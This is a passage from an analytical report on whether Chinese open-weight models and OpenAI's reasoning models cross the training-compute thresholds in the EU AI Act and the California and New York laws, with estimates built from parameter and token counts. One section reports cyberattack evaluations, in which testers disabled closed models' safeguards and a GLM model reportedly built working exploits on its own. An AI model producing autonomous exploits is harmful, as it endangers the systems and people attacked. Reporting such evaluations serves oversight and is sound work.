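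After pre-training, DeepSeek used 119,000 chip-hours to teach V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At the pre-training rate of computation, these stages raise the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers the chip-hours for all three stages at an assumed $2 each, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. That omission matters little for the EU total, because the European Commission also lets providers leave out exploratory research.

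### Why V3 needed so little compute

Most of the reduction in training compute comes from using only some of the experts for each token. If the model had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training on the same data would have required 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

Sparse models are harder to train because the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts tends to overuse a few of them. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones, which distributed tokens more evenly with little need for a penalty. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead and found that this improved benchmark scores.

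Other well-known features of V3 saved money without reducing the number of operations, which is what counts under the AI Act. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers performed the same operations faster. A scheduling method called DualPipe kept the chips computing while they exchanged data, which wasted less of the rented time. A less skilful company could have spent twice as much on the same training run and used the same amount of compute.

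In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well at release as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored highest on competitive programming problems and slightly below Claude on software engineering. It answered fewer factual questions correctly in English than either rival, but more in Chinese. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, ranks V3 above Meta's Llama 3.1. The largest Llama 3.1 model used more than eleven times as much training compute as V3.

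### V3 under the four laws

In the EU, V3 is a general-purpose AI model because it generates text and its training used 33 times the compute threshold in the Commission's indicator. DeepSeek put it on the EU market by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The presumption of systemic risk does not apply, and no plausible error in the compute estimate would change that.

The argument that V3 had high-impact capabilities anyway, because it matched leading models, was already weak when the rules began to apply in August 2025. The test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and by then those were reasoning models.

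V3 does not make DeepSeek a frontier developer under California or New York law. Its training would have needed 30 times the compute to reach the threshold, so DeepSeek's revenue is irrelevant.

China's rules apply because DeepSeek offers a chatbot and an API to the public in mainland China. Both run on its own models, so DeepSeek has to complete the full generative AI filing.

### R1 and V3.2

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model with the same architecture and size as V3. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems step by step. According to *LLMs4All*, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

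R1's training compute includes V3's pre-training, because the European Commission counts the training behind any weights that a developer builds on. R1's additional training would have had to use about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to push the total over 10^25. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, that would take 5.3 million H800 hours, almost twice as many as all of V3's training took.

V3.2, from late 2025, continues from the same base and still has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek reportedly used more than 10 per cent as much compute for its post-training as for pre-training. Ten per cent of V3's pre-training compute is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A more cautious estimate doubles that share and adds 2 trillion tokens of continued pre-training, which brings the total to about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

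Under the Commission's guidelines, V3, R1 and V3.2 are a single model because they all come from one large pre-training run. That model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring all three into compliance.

### V4-Pro before post-training

V4 came from new pre-training runs, so neither the old total nor the later deadline carries over. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report of that June, DeepSeek presents two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The summary gives "more than 32T" tokens for both, but the body is more exact and gives V4-Pro 33 trillion:

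6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro would need another 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.1 per cent more, to reach the EU threshold. With 32 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the gap 6.3 per cent. Rounding alone does not close the gap, since even true values just under 49.5 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would give 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP.

At this distance, though, the formula is too rough, because it leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the text before it. V4-Pro has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and in every layer a token attends to at least the 128 most recent tokens. Based on those dimensions, this local attention adds about 2 per cent to the formula's result. V4 also attends to a compressed version of the earlier text, which raises the addition to roughly 6 per cent in documents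 of around 4,000 tokens and further in longer ones.

A smaller error could make the estimate too high. The formula assumes that every parameter is used in multiplication, but looking up a token in the model's vocabulary table requires none. If DeepSeek included the table's 0.9 billion parameters in its 49 billion, the formula overstates the total by about 2 per cent. An exact count of the operations in pre-training alone could therefore fall on either side of 10^25.

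### V4-Pro's post-training and its specialists

DeepSeek's account of V4's post-training is fairly detailed but includes no compute figure. In the first of two stages, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, using software tools, following instructions and other fields. Each specialist learned from selected examples and then went through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort.

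In the second stage, DeepSeek combined more than ten specialist models into one through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, generates its own answers. At each token of an answer, a specialist acting as teacher supplies the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. For a mathematics problem, the student learns mainly from the mathematics specialist.

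This technique matters legally because the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teachers in distillation, whereas it counts the compute used to train every model whose weights a developer merges, for example by averaging them. DeepSeek says it chose distillation because merging weights often makes the result worse, but the choice also keeps what may be the most compute-intensive part of V4-Pro's post-training out of the EU total.

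The second stage still counts because the student's training updates its parameters directly. The student's practice answers are synthetic data, which also count unless DeepSeek made them public. The Commission's exclusion covers the training of the teachers but does not mention the compute they use to score answers, so that compute probably counts too under the general rule.

The missing 3 per cent corresponds to about a trillion tokens of ordinary training. Distillation uses more compute per token, because the student generates the token, a teacher scores it and the student then trains on it. This takes roughly ten operations per active parameter instead of six, so about 600 billion tokens would make up the 3 per cent. That is less than 2 per cent of the number used to pre-train V4-Pro.

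### Is V4-Pro presumed to pose systemic risk?

The Commission's guidance gives grounds for answering no. Its formula puts pre-training below 10^25, and it treats the extra work of attention as negligible in large dense models. Its rule on distillation excludes the teachers "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which fits specialists trained from the student's own base model. Given the 30 per cent tolerance, a company that honestly calculated 9.8 × 10^24 would also have no duty to notify.

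The argument for yes is that V4-Pro is already just below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the 30 per cent margin is meant for uncertainty, not for leaving out whole stages of training. DeepSeek has its own records of how much compute the second stage used. If V4-Pro's countable post-training took even a third of the share reported for V3.2, the total would pass 10^25.

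Some or all of the specialists' training may still count. If DeepSeek started the student from one specialist's weights instead of the base model's, that specialist's training counts, because the Commission includes the training behind any weights used as a starting point. A court could also decide that training the specialists from V4-Pro's base is part of V4-Pro's post-training. The broad wording of *Recital 111* would support that reading, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the court.

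The timing of the notification duty also counts against DeepSeek. The Commission expects a provider to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins, and to notify as soon as the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. A company that plans to use 97 per cent of the threshold on pre-training, with reinforcement learning and distillation still to come, should expect to cross it. DeepSeek also calls the released models preview versions, and any further training it gives V4-Pro counts towards the same total.

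V4-Pro has therefore probably passed 10^25 FLOP, in which case the presumption applies. The estimate is too close to that threshold for published parameter and token counts to confirm this, but DeepSeek could settle the question by publishing the compute used in the second stage.

If V4-Pro crossed the threshold, DeepSeek could still argue in rebuttal that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about three to six months, and it ranks the model below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests. A very small excess over the threshold would also help DeepSeek's case. But the same tests put V4-Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were also very recent. The Commission would have to decide whether a few months' lag is enough to take a model out of the most advanced group, and its guidelines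 don't specify a number of months.

### V4-Flash and its successor

V4-Flash is easier to classify. It has 13 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a quarter of the EU threshold and less than V3 used. V4-Flash would reach the threshold only if everything after pre-training used three times as much compute as pre-training did.

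V4-Flash is nevertheless a strong model. Its base version beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. When it has more time to reason, V4-Flash performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks. It falls behind V4-Pro mainly on factual knowledge and on the most complex tasks that involve using tools.

In September 2026 DeepSeek followed it with V4.1-Flash, a larger model that also accepts images. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens with at most 16 billion parameters active at a time. That gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, excluding the separate component that processes images. DeepSeek reports that the base model is comparable to V4-Pro's base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding.

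| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Extra compute needed to reach it, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (also the basis of R1 and V3.2) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 204% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 301% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 3% |
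| V4.1-Flash | at most 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | 131% |

V4.1-Flash makes it less important in practice whether V4-Pro is above the threshold. Within months, DeepSeek had a base model of similar quality trained with less than half the compute. Even if the Commission established that V4-Pro is above the threshold, DeepSeek could offer Europeans the newer model without the systemic-risk duties. However, V4.1-Flash has less room below the threshold than the estimate of 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies, because that estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expanded for this model.

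None of these models comes near the compute thresholds in the California and New York laws. V4-Pro, the largest, used about a tenth of the threshold amount, so a difference of a few per cent would not affect whether it meets them.

### What the European Commission has said and done

R1 drew attention in Brussels soon after its release. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a statement on the approach of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. According to the statement, DeepSeek had shown "that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The statement said that the threshold should change with the technology, that capability benchmarks should supplement it, and that the AI Office can designate a model based on its capabilities. In *DeepSeek*, the think tank CSIS expected the treatment of models such as R1 to become one of the office's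 first important decisions on how to interpret the Act.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no designation of a DeepSeek model, and neither it nor DeepSeek had disclosed a notification. DeepSeek may have notified the Commission confidentially, so the lack of a public notification does not show that it considers V4-Pro to be below the threshold. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, a news report based on an internal document, says the AI Office is closely monitoring the company over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals.

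The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Knowing whether DeepSeek received those questions would help show how the office classifies V4-Pro, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

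DeepSeek could be among the companies that received the Commission's requests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The requests went mainly to companies without an informal dialogue with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A separate round of questions that autumn concerned safety incidents, and its known recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

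The Commission could also designate V4-Pro for its capabilities or reach, without settling the compute question. The Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation, and DeepSeek trained V4 specifically for such work. European companies are adopting DeepSeek's models because they are cheap. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the Estonian firm Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to V3. But reach is harder to measure than capabilities, because a count of registered business users may miss companies that download the weights and run them on their own computers without registering with DeepSeek.

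### DeepSeek's ordinary duties in the EU

DeepSeek has duties in the EU even if all its models are below the threshold, because open models also need a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission can already fine the company for breaches involving V4 and V4.1-Flash.

For each release, DeepSeek must also prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and appoint an EU representative, unless the release meets the Commission's conditions for open source.

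Whether the open-source exemption covers V4-Pro depends on the same missing 3 per cent. If the presumption applies and DeepSeek has not rebutted it, the company must meet all of these duties as well as those of the stricter tier, however open the licence is.

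## Kimi, Qwen and GLM models of 2026

DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals in open-weight models are Moonshot AI, a start-up that makes Kimi; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes Qwen; and Z.ai, called Zhipu in China, which makes GLM. Their largest models of summer 2026, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, have about twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and are almost certainly above the EU threshold. The training compute of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 is 60 to 70 per cent of that threshold before post-training. None of these models is likely to be near the state threshold.

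### Kimi K2.5 and its two training runs

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. K2.5, which also accepts images, followed in January 2026. To make it, Moonshot trained K2's base model further on text and images, using 15 trillion more tokens according to the wiki AI Agent Knowledge Base. The language part kept K2's design, and Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, gives its active parameters more exactly as 32.6 billion.

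The first run took

6 × 32.6 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.03 × 10^24 FLOP

and the second took

6 × 32.6 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 2.93 × 10^24 FLOP

which makes about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The second run alone would put K2.5 at 29 per cent of the EU threshold. The European Commission counts both, because K2.5 builds on the weights from the first, so the correct share is 60 per cent. The sum is only 6 per cent of the state threshold. The component that processes images has about 425 million parameters, too few to change the result much.

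K2.5 is therefore probably below the EU threshold, though not by enough to be sure. To reach it, post-training and synthetic data would have to add another 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 68 per cent of the two runs combined, far more than the share of a little over 10 per cent that DeepSeek reported for V3.2. But Moonshot used a large-scale system to generate synthetic practice tasks when it trained K2, and compute spent on private synthetic data counts in the EU. Another 21 trillion tokens of training on the same weights would also take the total past 10^25 FLOP.

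K2 was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so Moonshot can argue that K2.5 is a later version of the same model and has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could reply that a second run as long as the first is a new large pre-training run and creates a new model. That would bring K2.5's deadline forward without reducing its compute.

### GLM-5 and the models built on it

Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on 28.5 trillion tokens with 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters active, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That gives

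6 × 40 × 10^9 × 28.5 × 10^12 ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

or 68 per cent of the EU threshold. Everything after pre-training would have to use 46 per cent as much compute again to close the gap.

The later versions are harder to classify. GLM-5.2 is about the same size as GLM-5 but can take in a million tokens at once instead of 200,000, which normally requires extra training on long texts. If Z.ai continued from GLM-5's weights, the training total includes the original 28.5 trillion tokens as well as the new ones. The family would reach 10^25 FLOP at a total of about 42 trillion tokens.

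GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes all of the new model's improvement to further training of GLM-5.2. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) describes this post-training as more extensive than GLM-5.2's. Without a compute figure for this post-training, nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether GLM-5.3 exceeds the EU threshold.

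The usual formula does not work for GLM-5.4 because of the model's "loop" design. Each token passes through the same group of layers several times, according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). The model has a little over 700 billion parameters, according to the Chinese technology news report *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (快科技, 2026). Z.ai opened it to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026, as TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported, and plans to publish the weights.

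The formula counts six operations per token for each active parameter, assuming that each is used once. A parameter in a layer that runs twice needs about twelve. If GLM-5.4 had as many active parameters and training tokens as GLM-5 and ran every layer twice, its training would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.8 × 10^24. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the number of repetitions could determine whether the EU presumption applies. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 is about as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters.

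### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Alibaba published the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model on 12 August. The card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. Neither card gives the number of training tokens.

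The formula can still show how many tokens each model would need to reach a threshold:

D = C ÷ (6 × P)

K3's pre-training would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion. Qwen3.8's would pass them at 17.5 trillion and 175 trillion. Chinese models of 2026 with known token totals were trained on 28.5 trillion (GLM-5), 30.5 trillion (K2.5, across both runs), 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 45 trillion (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). If K3 and Qwen3.8 fell within that range, pre-training would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for K3 and 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^25 for Qwen3.8.

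K3 could be below the EU threshold only if Moonshot trained it on unusually little data. Pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens, as in K2's first run, would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as for V4-Pro, and post-training would probably add the remaining 3 per cent needed to reach the threshold. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models for K3 and distilled them into one. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which the model practises tasks or takes tests. As with DeepSeek, the Commission excludes the specialists' training but counts the final model's.

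Qwen3.8 has even less room under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The known compute of Qwen-2.5 72B, a 2024 Alibaba model, implies about 18 trillion training tokens. Training Qwen3.8 on that much data would already take 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

K3 is much further from the state threshold. Even if it were pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens, its pre-training compute would be 28 per cent of the threshold. Post-training would have to use two and a half times as much compute as pre-training for the total to reach it.

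Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 17 billion active parameters, as its name indicates, and would need 98 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B would need about 62 trillion if they use all their parameters on every token. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Max only through its API (dsebastien, 2026, *Qwen 3.8*). Without their weights or published sizes, there is no reliable way to tell whether they reach the threshold.

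| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Position against the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Clearly below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.6 billion | 30.5 trillion in two runs | 6.0 × 10^24 | Probably below |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Probably below |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | Unknown | Unknown; at least 6.8 × 10^24 if built on GLM-5 | Not settled |
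| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | Assumed 28.5 to 45 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^24 | Probably below |
| Qwen3.8 (largest) | 95 billion | Assumed 28.5 to 45 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^25 | Almost certainly above |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Assumed 28.5 to 45 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^25 | Almost certainly above |

China's rules apply to all three companies regardless of these figures, because each offers the mainland public a service built on its own models.

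### How close these models came to the American frontier

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. K3 scored 57.1 on the index in July 2026, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 55.7. The next-highest open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

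*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen3.8-Max, the full version that Alibaba offers through its API, scored 58 in August, one point more than Opus 4.8 and two fewer than K3. GLM-5.3 scored 60, the same as K3. K3's score had risen by about three points since July, so scores are comparable only within the same month. Qwen3.8-27B, with about one per cent of Qwen3.8-Max's total parameters, scored 52, five points more than Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max.

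Other measures put the Chinese models further behind. scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the index gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. He instead computed a preliminary score for K3 on Epoch AI's capability index, which adjusts for benchmark difficulty, and found K3 to be 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leading American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests three to five months. Before K3, Epoch AI had found an average gap of seven months since 2023, and never less than four.

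K3 was also weaker at cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in one simulated attack K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't have had access to all of that ability.

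GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a capable model that may have fallen below every compute threshold. It matched K3 on the August index with 40 billion active parameters to K3's 104 billion. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, then GLM-5.3, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee recounts this in a joint report with another committee and says the developer rated the model as comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If GLM-5.3's total training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, in practice only a designation by the European Commission would bring it into the EU's stricter tier.

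This is partly because Chinese laboratories now get more performance out of each operation. *Kimi K3* (arxiviq) summarises Moonshot's claim that the K3 design is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that is right and K3 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a model with K2's design would have needed 5 × 10^25 to perform as well. The laws count only the operations a developer performed, which for K3 would be the 2 × 10^25.

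Some of K3's performance also comes from the compute it uses to answer, which none of the thresholds include. Moonshot's published results use the model's highest reasoning setting. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called K3 "very token hungry", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

The frontier has advanced since the summer. In November, 快科技 did not expect GLM-5.4 to overtake the leading American models, but expected the larger GLM-5.5, due in December, to match them in some areas.

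### Revenue and compute in the state laws

Alibaba's annual revenue is well over $100 billion, far above the $500 million threshold in the state laws, but that threshold matters only for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and none of Alibaba's models exceeds that amount. A model with five times Qwen3.8's active parameters, trained on about 35 trillion tokens, would exceed it. Alibaba would become a large frontier developer when it started that training run.

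If Moonshot trained a successor to K3 with more than 10^26 operations while its revenue was below $500 million, it would be a frontier developer with only the lighter duties. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it held a minority stake in Moonshot, but the two companies' revenues would be combined only if that stake gave Alibaba control.

GLM-5.5 is unlikely to be the first Chinese model over the state threshold. 快科技 reports that it has more than three trillion parameters. If its share of active parameters is about the same as Kimi K3's, it would have to be trained on roughly 150 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

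### Reaching a developer in China

If a Chinese model passed 10^26 operations, neither statute would exclude its developer for being abroad. SB 53 treats making a model available to others for use, modification or copying as deployment, and publishing weights fits that description well. The RAISE Act requires a link to New York State. On a broad reading, it covers such a model if a bank downloads the weights and operates the model on a server in Manhattan, even if the developer has no business in New York.

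It would be harder to bring the developer before a court. Under the US Constitution, a state court can normally hear such a case against an outside company only if the company deliberately directed its activities at the state and the case relates to those activities. Posting a file on a public repository is weak evidence that a company targeted the state, because the file is available worldwide. Selling to people in the state is much better evidence, and all three companies sell access to their models as well as giving away weights. Alibaba, for example, offers QwenWork subscriptions in the United States.

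Under K3's licence, a company that offers models as a service and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially (Willison, 2026). A large Californian cloud company that hosts K3 would therefore have a contract with Moonshot, which the state could cite in court. GLM-5 has the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can host it without dealing with Z.ai.

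Winning a case would not guarantee payment. Alibaba has American operations and its shares trade in New York, and refusing to pay could put both at risk. A start-up with no assets in the United States could probably ignore a fine, since courts rarely enforce another country's public penalties.

The states could not simply hold the American companies that use the weights responsible instead. Hosting a model does not make a company a frontier developer, and modifying one on a small budget probably doesn't either. Such modification can be extensive. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, continued K2.5's pre-training on a large, mostly code data set and then applied reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A company could do the same with a future Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking on the original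 developer's duties.

Officials may not know where a model is being used. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

### Licences, the EU code and representatives

The first step is easier under the EU rule, because Moonshot and Alibaba put K3 and Qwen3.8 on the EU market when they published the weights. If the models crossed the EU threshold, both companies should already have notified the European Commission.

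Either company could argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the models' index scores at release make that difficult. Their better argument is that the models trail by several months on broader tests and that K3's cyber results are weaker.

Even a successful rebuttal would not give them the open-source exemption. K3's revenue limit has much the same effect as the user limits the Commission rejects. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba's licence for the largest Qwen3.8 model has a similar clause for model services and coding assistants that earn more than $50 million a year. Both companies therefore probably have to provide technical documentation and appoint an EU representative. Z.ai can rely on the exemption for GLM-5 as long as the model stays below the EU threshold, and Alibaba can probably do so for Qwen3.8-27B, which has the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

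Providers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

An EU representative keeps the technical documentation available and deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. The Act does not require a provider to announce the appointment, so a company that has not announced a representative may still have one.

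## OpenAI's reasoning models and compute spent after pre-training

OpenAI does not publish the size of its leading models or the amount of data it trains them on, so outsiders cannot calculate their training compute as they can for DeepSeek or Kimi. For its reasoning models, the amount of training done after pre-training is also unknown, and it is a growing part of the total. The EU, California and New York count that later training but not the compute a finished model uses to answer users, although much of a reasoning model's performance comes from the latter.

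### Where a reasoning model's compute goes

To build a reasoning model, a developer starts with an ordinary pre-trained language model and fine-tunes it on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions with the intermediate steps written out. The developer then trains the model on difficult problems using reinforcement learning. The starting model for OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

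Reinforcement learning uses compute in two ways. The model first has to generate its attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training on an attempt then takes the usual six. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is

C ≈ 8 × P × T

where P is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens generated. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters and generated roughly 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That matches an estimate by Ege Erdil, cited in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, of about 6 × 10^23, or a fifth of the compute for pre-training.

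Developers may also discard many of the attempts. If they train on only one in four, the model generates four tokens for every token it is trained on. Generation then takes eight operations per active parameter for every six used for training, so it accounts for more than half of the compute.

The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely between models. Nvidia used 140,000 H100 hours, or roughly 10^23 FLOP, for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute of the Llama model it started from. Microsoft used less than 10^20 FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning. Both models scored well on benchmarks, partly because their developers had first fine-tuned them on solutions written by other reasoning models, so a good score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model went through.

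Once the model is in use, it spends further compute generating reasoning before each answer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark data to compare the gains from this compute with those from reinforcement learning. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute at the time of answering typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will require models to reason for longer. If so, much of the future improvement in reasoning models will come from compute that no threshold includes.

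### Which of this compute each law counts

| Use of compute | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts during reinforcement learning | Counts, including discarded attempts, unless the data are public | Counts on the natural reading |
| Updating the model during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
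| Training a separate reward model | Does not count | Not specified |
| Thinking while answering users | Does not count | Does not count |

The definition in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers "computing for" the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words. A model has to attempt problems during reinforcement learning, so the compute used to generate those attempts belongs in the total.

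California and New York count only the computing power used to train a model, so the compute it uses to answer customers' questions doesn't count. The EU presumption also depends on training compute. The European Commission's general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities explains what belongs in training compute, so it would be a stretch to apply it to the thinking a model does when answering, which doesn't change the model's parameters. China's rules have no compute test.

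The compute used for a chain of reasoning therefore counts if the model generates the reasoning during training, but not if it does so while answering a customer. This distinction is less clear if a developer later trains a model on the answers it gave customers. In the EU, the compute that generated those answers would then seem to count toward that model's total, because the answers would be private synthetic data.

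The time a reasoning model spends on an answer can still indirectly affect its status in the EU, because longer reasoning improves its benchmark results, which are among the criteria for designation.

### o1, o3 and the mini models

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes o1 and o3 only as speculative entries without a figure, but its separate analysis of OpenAI's spending allows a rough range for o1. In that analysis, Epoch AI assumed that the reasoning models released up to early 2025 needed an additional 1 to 30 per cent of the compute used for their base models, which it presumed to be GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 10 per cent chance that the true value was lower and a 10 per cent chance that it was higher.

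With the additional training, o1's total is between 1.0 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI considers it about 90 per cent likely that GPT-4o alone passed the EU threshold, and o1's total includes GPT-4o's training if o1 started from that model. The evidence is weak because the range for GPT-4o is a judgement.

The range for GPT-4o mini is 1 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^25 FLOP, so o1-mini and o3-mini come to between 1.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. Both are probably below the EU threshold. o4-mini probably is too, though Epoch AI gives no range for it. These estimates don't settle how the laws treat a small model that learned from a larger one.

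o3 had much more reinforcement learning. At its announcement, OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1, and Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved around a quarter of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A model with so little training in total could hardly have done that.

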